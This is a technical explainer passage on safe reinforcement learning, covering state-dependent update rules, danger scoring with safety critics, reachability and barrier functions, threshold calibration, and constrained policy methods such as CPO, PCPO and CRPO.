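# Switching policy update rules according to danger level in safe reinforcement learning

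## Why one update rule may not suit every state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to earn reward. Safe reinforcement learning trains the agent to do this while avoiding harm, such as a collision. Every such method needs an update rule, the formula that uses the agent's experience to change its behaviour. The simplest methods apply one rule to all experience, while others change the rule according to how dangerous the situation is. These methods follow reward alone when the agent is safe and also penalise expected harm when it is at risk. They may override the agent's action when harm is near and train it on the replacement.

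### States, actions and policies

A vehicle driving towards a wall can be modelled as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the vehicle's distance from the wall, d metres. The action is a speed u between 0 and 2 metres per second, held for one second, so the new distance is d − u. A negative distance means a collision. The reward is u, one point for each metre driven.

A policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a distribution over actions. It is usually a neural network, but for the vehicle a simple formula is enough: u = w·d + b, where learning adjusts the parameters w and b. Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 2 are set to 2. The vehicle starts with w = 0 and b = 1.5, so it drives at 1.5 metres per second at any distance. If it begins 10 metres from the wall, its distance falls to 8.5, 7, 5.5, 4, 2.5 and then 1 metre, and it hits the wall on the seventh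 step.

An agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, the vehicle that stops exactly at the wall earns 10 points and the one that crashes earns 10.5, so reward alone gives the agent no reason to brake.

A value function gives a policy's expected return from a state, and an action-value function, Q(s, a), gives its expected return after taking action a in state s. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark that tests safe agents in scenes built on the video game Doom, uses these standard definitions. In realistic problems, neither function is known in advance, so many agents learn an estimate of one, called the critic, alongside the policy. Safe methods often add a safety critic, which predicts future cost or the probability of harm.

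Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They estimate how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected return, then move all the parameters in the direction that raises it. Two of them, TRPO and PPO, are among the most widely used general-purpose algorithms, according to *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024). Adding safety can require only a small change to the method. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) starts from REINFORCE, the textbook policy gradient, and adds a critic that estimates discounted future cost, so that the same step raises reward and lowers cost.

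Learners also differ in the experience they can use. An on-policy learner updates from what its current policy has just done, whereas an off-policy learner can also use actions from an older policy or another controller. An off-policy learner usually samples from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state). The difference matters when a safety module changes actions. In *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a module checks each action the driving agent proposes and replaces risky ones with safer ones. The agent executes the replacement and saves that transition to the buffer, which then holds actions the policy never chose. An off-policy learner can train on these actions, but they violate an on-policy learner's assumption that its data come from its current policy.

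### Limits on the average and limits at every step

Most safe reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward and counts it as a separate signal, the cost. For the vehicle, let the cost be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the standard way to combine the two signals. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost over an episode, and L for a limit. The problem is then:

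maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ L

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha et al., 2025) centers on the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that most CMDP methods work with cumulative cost.

The limit applies to cost averaged over the steps of an episode and over episodes, so with L = 0.1, a vehicle that wrecks itself on one trip in ten complies. Many real requirements do not allow this. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface; a good record with earlier glasses does not make up for dropping one. The paper defines a state-wise CMDP, in which the cost of every transition must stay within a bound. For the vehicle, this means u ≤ d at every step, so lower costs at other steps cannot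 offset an excess at one. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) makes this difference explicit.

Some constraints fall in between. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a version where the cumulative cost must stay under its threshold with probability one. This removes the averaging over episodes but still lets an agent make up for a bad step later in the same episode. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost along a trajectory instead of the sum.

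*FISAR* (2020) rewrites a per-step constraint as a cumulative one by counting 1 for each step that violates it and 0 for every other step, then setting the limit to zero. Since the count is never negative, its average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. A CMDP can therefore require that a constraint never be violated. However, the count is the same for minor and severe violations, and it stays at zero until a violation happens, so it gives the learner no warning that one is near.

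An agent may also satisfy a constraint now but be unable to keep satisfying it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that meet the constraint now from states where the policy will keep meeting it. At 1 metre, the example vehicle has not collided with anything, but its starting policy would cause a collision at the next step. The vehicle could still stop because it sets its speed directly, whereas a heavy lorry at the same distance and speed could not stop in time.

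Methods also differ in whether they reach state-wise safety only once training has converged or keep every intermediate policy safe too. Zhao and colleagues find that guarantees during training come with more conservative exploration and often require much prior knowledge about the environment.

### What goes wrong with a single rule

The problem with relying on averages predates deep learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning policies that maximise expected return where it also matters to keep performance reasonable or respect safety constraints, during learning, deployment or both. It divides methods into those that change the criterion the agent optimises and those that use outside knowledge or a measure of risk to change how the agent explores.

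Their survey describes a small example by Heger with two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ. The second has an expected return and a worst case of 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises expected return picks the first, which is one point better on average but 266 points worse in the worst case. Heger proposed ranking actions by their worst outcome instead. Gaskett later tested that rule in a simulated cliff world with random outcomes and found it extremely pessimistic. This earlier work had already shown both of the failures that concern safe learning today, rare disasters and excessive caution.

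Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measure the first failure in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10, which has a mean cost of 10 and so meets a limit of 25. They then trained five standard algorithms that constrain expected cost on navigation tasks where a simulated robot must move among hazards, and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. Depending on the policy, the ten episodes with the highest cost averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on mean cost, so the mean was enough to show that they were unsafe. The clearest case of the mean hiding the danger is constrained policy optimisation (CPO) on the task PointGoal1, where the mean cost was only 19 but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. This policy also performed poorly on the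 task, with a return of 2.9 compared with more than 25 for three of the other algorithms.

A low average cost can also mislead when comparing algorithms. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), the RCPO algorithm had the lowest average cost of the constrained methods, 1.17. Another algorithm averaged 1.52 but scored higher on both of the paper's safety rates (99.6 against 98.5 per cent, and 94.4 against 91.7), which measure robustness to bounded errors in the robot's observations.

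A heavier penalty can prevent the crash but also stop the vehicle where it is in no immediate danger. Suppose the learner takes one gradient step of size 0.1 to lower the speed at 1 metre. Both w and b fall by 0.1. The speed at 1 metre drops from 1.5 to 1.3, which is still a crash, but the speed at 10 metres drops from 1.5 to 0.4, because the change in w is multiplied by the distance. After three such steps the policy is u = 1.2 − 0.3d. The vehicle no longer crashes from 1 metre, but it also doesn't move from 4 metres or more, where no single step could have caused a crash. Reward updates from the distant states push w back up, so a learner that balances them against the penalty can find a sensible slope, unless the penalty is too large.

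Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) observed the same thing in a neural network in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. Their agent had to cross an island on a grid without stepping into water, which brought a negative reward and ended the episode. After early failures, it assigned uniformly low action values to the whole grid and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start, where it was safe but seldom reached the goal. A second agent, which also received the distance to the nearest water as an input, learned low values for cells beside the water and higher values further away, and completed the task. This is good evidence that an agent needs information about where the danger is, but weaker evidence for switching update rules, because the study changed the policy's input and kept the same update rule.

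*BEE* (2026) provides more direct support. It trains robots from corrections to their actions and learns a separate penalty weight, called a multiplier, for each state. The multiplier stayed near zero in states where the policy already agreed with the corrected action and grew large in some of the others. A single global multiplier would have had to average over the two groups. However, the penalty in *BEE* measures disagreement with a correction, and states may not separate as clearly when the penalty measures harm.

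One family of methods that Tetteh and Fleming tested used a gate to switch objectives by state, maximising return in states that a critic predicted to be feasible (states from which some policy can avoid violation) and minimising violation elsewhere. On PointGoal1, as the constraints tightened, return fell towards zero while violation in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above roughly 130, against the same limit of 25. These were single training runs, and the cause is uncertain. One explanation they offer is that the task requires the robot to cross the states where the hazards are. On some locomotion tasks, by contrast, an ordinary global penalty with a stricter internal limit was enough, again in single runs. Switching is therefore most useful where danger is confined to certain states and the agent can do most of its task outside them.

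### Three rules for three levels of danger

The full scheme starts with two thresholds on a state's danger level, which estimates how close the state is to unavoidable or immediate harm. For the vehicle, distance can serve as a proxy for danger, and its top speed determines the thresholds.

| Danger level | Distance from the wall | Result of driving at full speed | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 m or more | No collision within two steps | Follow reward alone |
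| Risky | From 2 m up to 4 m | Collision on the second step | Follow reward, minus a penalty on expected cost |
| Critical | Below 2 m | Collision on the next step | Let a safety filter replace the action if needed, and learn from the correction |

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. The correction is the difference between the proposed action and the executed one. The critical band matches a definition in *SafeAdapt* (2026), where a state is safety-critical if at least one available action is unsafe. On its first run from 10 metres, the vehicle makes five of its seven moves from safe states, one from a risky state and one from a critical state.

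Even when the rule is chosen by state, an update in one state can affect the others, because all three updates act on the same w and b. A correction at 1 metre, for example, still changes the speed at 10 metres. The switch controls which signal each piece of experience contributes.

No standard algorithm combines exactly these three rules. Published methods implement two or three of the parts, and they differ in what the switch applies to. An early related algorithm, PI-SRL, from *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), pairs a function that rates the risk of each state with a safe but mediocre baseline behaviour. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes maximising return under the constraint in states where violation can be avoided, and minimising the size of future violations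 in states where it cannot. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) uses three modes (reward only, reward and cost together, cost only), but it picks one mode for the whole policy based on the policy's average cost.

Other work addresses dangerous states. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a cost penalty to produce an approximately safe action, then corrects that action step by step if a safety critic still scores it above a threshold. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) filters actions during training and discusses penalties that grow with the size of the correction. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) also combines filtered training with a safety term, and reports that a humanoid robot could avoid obstacles and climb stairs without the filter after training.

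*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) comes closest to a general recommendation, advising soft penalties during training combined with hard filters during execution. This advice covers the risky and critical rows of the table, but it assigns the methods by phase, while the three-way scheme assigns them by state.

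## Measuring danger and setting the thresholds

Distance was enough to sort the example vehicle's states because the vehicle has a known top speed and can stop at once. Few agents have such a convenient measure, so researchers mainly use four other signals: discounted future cost, the probability of failure, the worst future value of a constraint, and a hand-written barrier function. The signals differ in how much a designer must know about the dynamics (the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action) and in how long before harm they start to rise.

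### Four ways to score a state

Discounted future cost is the usual choice in CMDP methods. The safety critic Q_C(s, a) estimates the total cost that follows action a in state s, discounted in the same way as reward. The learner trains the critic on single recorded steps, moving Q_C(s, a) towards this target:

target = c + γ·Q_C(s′, a′)

Here c is the cost of the step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. This needs no model of the dynamics, but it does need data that includes harm, since a critic trained only on zero costs has no basis for predicting anything else.

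Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic to predict the probability of failure. With I(s) equal to 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, their target is:

target = I(s) + (1 − I(s))·γ·Q(s′, a′)

The factor 1 − I(s) stops the count at the first failure, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score is a true probability only when γ is 1. A lower γ shrinks the score more for failures that are further away, so the score gives less advance warning. For example, the vehicle that always drives at 1.5 metres per second is certain to crash from any distance. With γ = 0.9, it scores 0.9 at 1 metre, where it crashes on the next step, and 0.9^7, or about 0.48, at 10 metres, where it crashes on the seventh. With γ = 0.5, the score at 10 metres is below 0.01.

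The third signal comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can be kept in. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from a constraint function h(s), which is positive when the state violates the constraint and more negative the further it is from doing so. For the vehicle, h = −d. The danger level is the worst value that h will ever take under the policy:

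V_h(s) = the maximum of h over the current state and all future states

If V_h(s) is zero or less, the policy never violates the constraint from s. The worst value from now on is either the present value or the worst value from the next state on, so V_h(s) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)}. The critic trains on a discounted version of this:

target = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), Q_h(s′, a′)}

Training again uses recorded steps and no model, although the theory assumes deterministic dynamics. The designer must supply a graded h, but gets a signal that should turn positive as soon as the policy is heading for a violation, however many steps away. Yu and colleagues checked this on a simple system with position, velocity and limited acceleration, where a numerical solver can compute the true set of safe states. The set their critic learned closely matched it.

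The early warning depends on h being smooth. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that see only camera images. People can label an image as a failure but can't easily say how close a safe image is to one. A classifier trained on such labels gives nearly the same score to all safe images, and the score jumps at the edge of failure, so the danger level computed from it rises late. Adding a penalty on steep changes cut the largest one-step jump from 1.2 to 0.17 in a simulated driving task. The classifier stayed about as accurate and needed no extra labels.

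A barrier function B(s) is positive in the states the designer considers safe. An action passes the test if it leaves enough of the margin intact:

B(s′) ≥ α·B(s), with α at least 0 and less than 1

With B = d and α = 0.5, the vehicle could cover at most half the remaining distance in one step. The shortfall, α·B(s) − B(s′), can serve as the danger level of a proposed action. A hand-written barrier needs no training, so it works before the agent has ever crashed. However, the designer has to predict s′, and every safe state must have at least one action that meets the condition. B = d fails this requirement for the heavy lorry, which can't stop in time. Its barrier would have to subtract the braking distance, v²/(2b) for speed v and deceleration b.

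Yu and colleagues compared a barrier with their own reachability method on a simulated drone that had to follow a circle while staying between altitudes of 0.5 and 1.5 metres. By the end of training, the barrier-based agent stayed within the limits, but it classed the whole permitted band as unsafe at the non-zero vertical speeds they plotted, so it flew horizontally instead of following the circle. The reachability agent followed the circle closely and also stayed within the limits. The barrier's settings were chosen by rule of thumb, so better tuning might have reduced the difference.

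| Signal | What it needs to know about the dynamics | When it starts to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted future cost | Nothing, but it needs recorded costs | Earlier with a higher γ |
| Probability of failure | Nothing, but it needs recorded failures | Earlier with a higher γ |
| Worst future constraint value | Nothing if learned, but it needs a graded h | As soon as the policy is heading for a violation, if h is smooth and the critic accurate |
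| Hand-written barrier | Enough to predict the next state | When the margin shrinks faster than α allows |

### Average harm and worst harm

Discounted cost and worst future cost can rank the same two states in opposite orders. Suppose a vehicle must keep 10 metres behind the car in front, and the cost each second is the number of metres it falls short. From state A, the vehicle follows 1 metre too close for ten seconds. From state B, it keeps the full gap for nine seconds and then closes to 2 metres.

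| State | Mean cost | Discounted cost (γ = 0.9) | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 6.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 8 |

A switch based on mean or discounted cost would rank A as more dangerous than B, even though B nearly ends in a collision. Yu and colleagues object to cumulative costs for this reason. The difference between the two signals matters most when costs are graded and can recur. If the only harm is a crash that ends the episode and the dynamics are deterministic, both signals identify the same states as leading to a crash.

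### Choosing the two thresholds

Each threshold can miss a dangerous state that scores below it or raise a false alarm for a harmless state that scores above it. When the lower threshold misses a dangerous state, the policy gets a plain reward update, with nothing to discourage it from entering that state. A false alarm at the upper threshold may cause an action to be replaced for no benefit, which lowers reward and changes the training data. The lower threshold should therefore miss very few dangerous states, while the upper one can be more selective.

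In a hypothetical example, an engineer collects 1,000 states from held-out episodes, which were not used in training. Harm followed 100 of these states within ten steps. The danger thresholds are 0.2 and 0.6.

| Danger score | States | Followed by harm | Mean score | Observed frequency of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 760 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 150 | 25 | 0.35 | 16.7% |
| Above 0.6 | 90 | 70 | 0.75 | 77.8% |

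At 0.2, the score misses 5 of the 100 dangerous states and raises 145 false alarms among the 900 harmless ones. At 0.6, it misses 30 and raises 20 false alarms. Lowering a single threshold from 0.6 to 0.2 would therefore catch 25 more dangerous states but raise 125 more false alarms, or five for each extra dangerous state caught. That is worthwhile if a false alarm only adds a mild penalty to an update, but may not be if it replaces the action. With two thresholds, the 25 dangerous states in the middle band get a penalised update, but no filter steps in. If the potential harm is severe enough, the upper threshold should be lowered.

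Srinivasan and colleagues showed how much the choice of threshold can change behaviour. Their simulated agent could reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route around them, and random noise disturbed its movements. The agent took the longer route when they allowed only actions with a predicted failure probability of up to 0.05, and it crossed the bridge when the limit was 0.2.

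A threshold can also change with the failure rate measured during training. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) recomputes its threshold in every round of training as (1 − γ)(χ − F), where χ is the permitted failure rate and F is the whole policy's failure rate in the previous round. A higher F therefore tightens the check in every state. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and F = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0005. If F rises above χ, the threshold turns negative, which no probability can satisfy, and the agent takes the lowest-scoring action among those it samples.

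*AnySafe* (2025) proves that, with a perfectly solved reachability value function, shifting the threshold after training gives the same result as retraining with the new margin. The paper applies this to a filter that works on camera images, but the result holds more generally because adding a constant to h at every step adds the same constant to its maximum. A designer can therefore use one trained critic for both thresholds. A cost of 0 or 1 per step lacks this advantage, because moving the line at which a step counts as harmful changes the costs.

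### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

Danger scores fluctuate from step to step. With an upper threshold of 0.6, scores of 0.58, 0.62, 0.59 and 0.61 would change the rule at every step. Engineers avoid this with hysteresis, where the agent enters the critical band above 0.6 but leaves it only below, say, 0.5. The gap between the two thresholds should be wider than the critic's ordinary noise. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) gives similar advice for a controller that picks between a learned policy and a safe fallback. Its threshold has to be large enough that small local variations in the critic don't keep triggering a switch near the goal.

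Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) test separate thresholds in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*. They first train a safety policy in simulation. A second policy then learns to reach goals, while a switch selects which of the two acts. The switch changes the acting policy rather than the update rule, but the problem of setting the thresholds is the same.

Their main risk score is the number of steps the safety policy would need to bring the system back to a stable state, averaged over the worst 10 per cent of predicted outcomes. The true number of steps jumps from finite to infinite where recovery becomes impossible, but a neural network's output varies smoothly, so it can rate an unrecoverable state as recoverable. They therefore add a second critic, trained on Yu and colleagues' target, and set the risk to its maximum when this critic predicts that the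 constraint value will come within 0.1 of a violation. The second critic alone gave very poor results in their early tests, so reachability was useful here only as a supplement.

On CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, the safety policy took over when its predicted recovery time exceeded 70 steps. It handed back control when the predicted time after the goal policy's proposed action fell below 30. With both thresholds at 30, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached few of its goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals but made many more mistakes. The 70/30 pair gave the best compromise. On a simulated drone, however, equal thresholds were safest, and a 20/10 pair was much less stable. A gap between the thresholds is worth trying, but it has to be tuned for each task.

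Whether a state between the entry and exit thresholds counts as critical depends on the steps before it. An off-policy learner that switches update rules samples transitions from its buffer in random order, so it has to store each transition's danger band on collection. The stored bands go out of date as the critic changes.

### Checking calibration on held-out episodes

Forecasts are calibrated if events given probability p occur about a fraction p of the time (the standard meaning, used in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* by Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025). To check a danger score, an engineer runs the current policy on fresh episodes, groups the states by score and compares the mean score in each group with the observed frequency of harm. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the states.

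In the invented example, the gaps are 0.013, 0.183 and 0.028 in the lowest, middle and highest bands. The weighted average is only 0.04 because 76 per cent of the states are in the lowest band, where the score is nearly right. The gaps around the thresholds are more informative than this average, since in the middle band the critic predicts harm twice as often as it occurs.

A discounted score will fail this check even if the critic is perfect. For example, the vehicle's score was 0.48 when a crash was certain. Isotonic regression can correct the scale by fitting a curve from the scores to the observed frequencies. Because this curve never decreases, a dangerous state that scores below a harmless one will never move above it.

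The held-out episodes need labels showing whether harm occurred. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which selects safe training data from existing recordings, tested a version that replaced the labelled episodes with people's preferences between pairs of recordings and set the threshold at a fixed quantile of the scores. This version was safe on only four of fifteen tasks.

Whole episodes are also better evidence than the same number of single states, because neighbouring states in an episode resemble each other. *Certify, Then Select* (2026) calibrates by episode to set safety margins around its forecasts of a moving hazard. It ranks the scores of n calibration episodes from smallest to largest and, for a tolerated failure rate ε, takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 episodes and ε = 0.05, that is the 95th score. The chance of a violation in a new episode is then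 at most 5 per cent plus the chance of an error in predicting the robot's own motion.

The same idea can set a lower danger threshold. The engineer takes 99 episodes that ended in harm, records the highest danger score each reached before the harm, and sets the threshold at the fifth smallest of these scores. The probability that a new harmful episode never reaches this threshold beforehand is then at most 5 per cent. Collecting 99 failures is difficult outside a simulator. The guarantee requires the calibration episodes and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. Every policy update undermines this condition, so the calibration needs repeating during training.

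### When the danger score is wrong

A critic trained only on safe actions has little evidence about unsafe ones. Nakamura and colleagues describe this problem in critics that learn alongside a safety policy. The replay buffer fills with that policy's cautious actions, but in use the critic must evaluate the actions of a separate task policy. They therefore fill half the buffer with trajectories that the task policy generates inside a learned world model, where unsafe actions do no damage. They tested this on a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. A filter whose critic was trained without the mixed data moved the arm erratically and spilled sweets in 20 per cent of trials. Spills were less frequent with the mixed data, but the paper plots only ten runs for each method.

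Another option is to treat missing evidence as a danger. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, train a critic that outputs both a predicted risk and a measure of how little data supports it. Each has its own threshold, and exceeding either hands control to a recovery policy. They report 13.4 to 57.1 per cent fewer unsafe events than recovery-based methods that use risk alone. The CartPole failures in Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' experiments suggest why this could help. With the 70/30 thresholds, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. In a typical failure, the critics' predictions differed sharply just beforehand. With the same thresholds, one pre-trained safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs and another led to more than 25, so the quality of the critics and the safety policy matters at least as much as the thresholds.

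Early in training the critic is wrong almost everywhere, because it has seen few failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues bias their critic towards caution by adding a loss term that raises the predicted cost of the current policy's actions relative to those in the buffer. They report up to 50 per cent fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods. Some failures are still unavoidable, because the agent has to fail to learn what a failure is. Srinivasan and colleagues move these first failures into a separate training environment where they do little harm.

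Too much caution can flatten the score, so that it no longer shows the policy which way safety lies. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, presented the Uncertain Safety Critic at the AAMAS 2026 conference to deal with this. It concentrates the bias on samples where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. For each sample they compute an uncertainty score:

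u(s, a) = g·(Σ gᵢᵀgᵢ + δI)⁻¹·gᵀ

Here g is a row of numbers measuring how much the critic's prediction for (s, a) changes with each of the critic's parameters, and gᵢ is the same for sample i in the batch. I is the identity matrix, and the small constant δ keeps the inverse stable. The score is large when the prediction depends on parameters that the rest of the batch hardly constrains. The biasing term has weight log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. As printed, this term raises the cost of recorded actions relative to random ones, the opposite of what Bharadhwaj and colleagues' term does. A refinement step then moves the predicted costs of the most uncertain samples towards those of similar samples with low uncertainty.

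Their results on CarButton1, where a simulated car must press buttons while avoiding hazards, show the trade-off. DDPG is a standard off-policy algorithm, used here without constraints.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 6.20 | 9.50 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 5.12 | 5.96 |
| Conservative safety critic | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.38 | 6.01 |

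The headline reduction of about 40 per cent in violations is relative to DDPG. The other two critics had slightly lower costs than the new method on this task, but the new method earned a higher reward. Its mean cost stayed above the listed limit on four of the six tasks.

Comparing the critics with the true hazard map of another task is more informative for a method that switches update rules. The Uncertain Safety Critic had the smallest error in the slope of the cost, 0.10 against 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. The conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, 0.04 against 0.08. Because a penalised update follows the slope and a threshold relies on the contrast, these results are better evidence for using the Uncertain Safety Critic to train the policy in risky states than for using it to decide which states are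 risky.

Danger depends on the policy, so even an accurate danger score goes out of date when the policy changes. The vehicle's starting policy hits the wall from every distance, but the policy after three penalty steps, u = 1.2 − 0.3d, is safe at 4 metres or more. From 1 metre, this later policy survives the next step but crashes on the one after. A critic that estimates danger under the current policy would therefore score 5 metres as certain to end in a crash at the start and as safe three updates later.

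Yu and colleagues distinguish the states that are safe under one policy from the largest feasible set, where at least one policy could stay safe. A critic can learn the largest feasible set by scoring each state as if the safest action were taken at every future step. This best-case score doesn't change as the policy trains, but it also doesn't show whether the current policy will crash. A designer could reasonably use the current policy's score for the lower threshold, since the penalty is meant to change what that policy does, and the best-case score for the upper threshold, since a filter can prevent harm only where a safe action still exists.

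Old data cause a related error. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the buffer contains data from an early, random policy, a careful action can look dangerous because that policy followed it with reckless ones. They instead train the critic on a small buffer of recent episodes, collected while a filter blocked unsafe actions. The resulting score measures the danger of the policy with the filter on, so it may be too low for the trained policy without the filter.

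## Switching the rule for the whole policy

A learner can use a danger score to choose an update rule for each state, but a simpler method is to choose one rule for a whole batch of episodes. The learner measures the current policy's average cost over the batch and compares it with the limit to decide which rule to apply.

Suppose the example vehicle is allowed to crash on at most 10 trips in 100. If it crashes on 12, a policy-level switch uses the whole batch to reduce crashes, including the moves made 10 metres from the wall. If it crashes on 8, the switch uses the whole batch to increase reward, including the moves made 1 metre from the wall. State-level switching, as in feasible policy iteration, would treat near and far moves differently in both cases, but it needs a reliable danger score for every state, while a policy-level switch needs only the average crash rate.

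### Constrained Policy Optimization

The best-known starting point is CPO, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe learning algorithms, describes CPO as TRPO with an added cost constraint.

CPO predicts how a change to the policy would affect reward and cost, using data from the current policy. The prediction relies on the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in state s. For any two policies π and π′, the discounted returns satisfy:

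R(π′) − R(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Here A is the advantage under π, but the average is over states and actions that π′ would visit. The same identity holds for cost. A learner can't sample the states of a policy it hasn't run, so CPO uses the states of the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this substitute has the same value and gradient as the true function at the current policy. The substitute becomes less reliable as the policy moves away, so CPO limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and the new one. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

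For a neural network, CPO approximates the reward and cost as linear in the parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic, as *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) describes. If x is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes:

maximise g_R·x
subject to e + g_C·x ≤ 0 and ½·xᵀHx ≤ δ

The vectors g_R and g_C are the gradients of return and cost, and e = C(π) − L is the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, and δ is the largest permitted change.

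If the best step for reward alone meets the cost condition, CPO takes it. Otherwise it moves in the direction H⁻¹(g_R − ν·g_C), with ν just large enough to bring the predicted cost to the limit. In effect, CPO penalizes cost with a weight that it recalculates at every update.

Sometimes no permitted step reaches the limit. The largest predicted reduction in cost within the KL bound is √(2δ·g_CᵀH⁻¹g_C). When e is greater than this, CPO ignores reward and takes the step that achieves the reduction, known as the recovery step:

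x = −√(2δ / (g_CᵀH⁻¹g_C)) · H⁻¹g_C

An example with two parameters shows all the cases. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, so a step can be at most 1 unit long. Let g_R = (1, 0) and g_C = (1, −1). A step can then reduce the cost by at most √2, or about 1.41.

| Excess cost e | Weight on cost ν | CPO step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
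| 0 | 0.5 | (0.71, 0.71) | +0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Reward ignored | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | −1.41 |

CPO therefore already contains a plain reward step, a penalised step and a pure cost step, and it picks one for the whole policy. Because the linear predictions can be wrong, it then runs a line search, which shortens the step if the new policy's estimated cost is too high.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for a separate recovery rule. PCPO first takes the full reward step, ignoring cost, and then moves to the nearest point where the predicted cost meets the limit. In the example, the reward step is always (1, 0). With e = 0, the projection moves it to (0.5, 0.5), which gains less reward than CPO's step. With e = 2, the projection moves it to (−0.5, 1.5). This removes the whole excess in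 one update, whereas CPO's recovery step removes 1.41 of it, but the PCPO step is 1.58 units long, well outside the region where the linear predictions were meant to hold.

The theory reflects this trade-off. If the current policy meets the limit, PCPO's next policy satisfies:

C(π′) ≤ L + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. If the current policy exceeds the limit, the bound loosens as the excess grows. CPO has a bound of the same form. Yang and colleagues describe the worst case as tolerable for small steps, but the bound is very loose at typical settings. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows an excess of about 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound excludes no policy. It still shows that smaller steps reduce the possible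 excess.

PCPO performed better in practice than its bound suggests. Yang and colleagues tested it on two simulated robot tasks with safety limits and two traffic tasks with fairness limits, and report 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15 per cent more reward than earlier methods.

### Alternating between reward and cost

Xu, Liang and Lan (2021) use a simpler switch in *CRPO*. In each round, the algorithm estimates the policy's average cost and compares it with the limit plus a small tolerance, η. If the cost is within this bound, CRPO adds the current policy to a list and takes one ordinary step to increase the reward. Otherwise it takes one step to reduce the cost. If the policy violates several constraints, this step can target any one of them. With a limit of 25 and η = 0.5, a cost of 25.4 leads to a reward step and 25.6 to a cost step. At the end, CRPO returns a policy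 chosen at random from the list.

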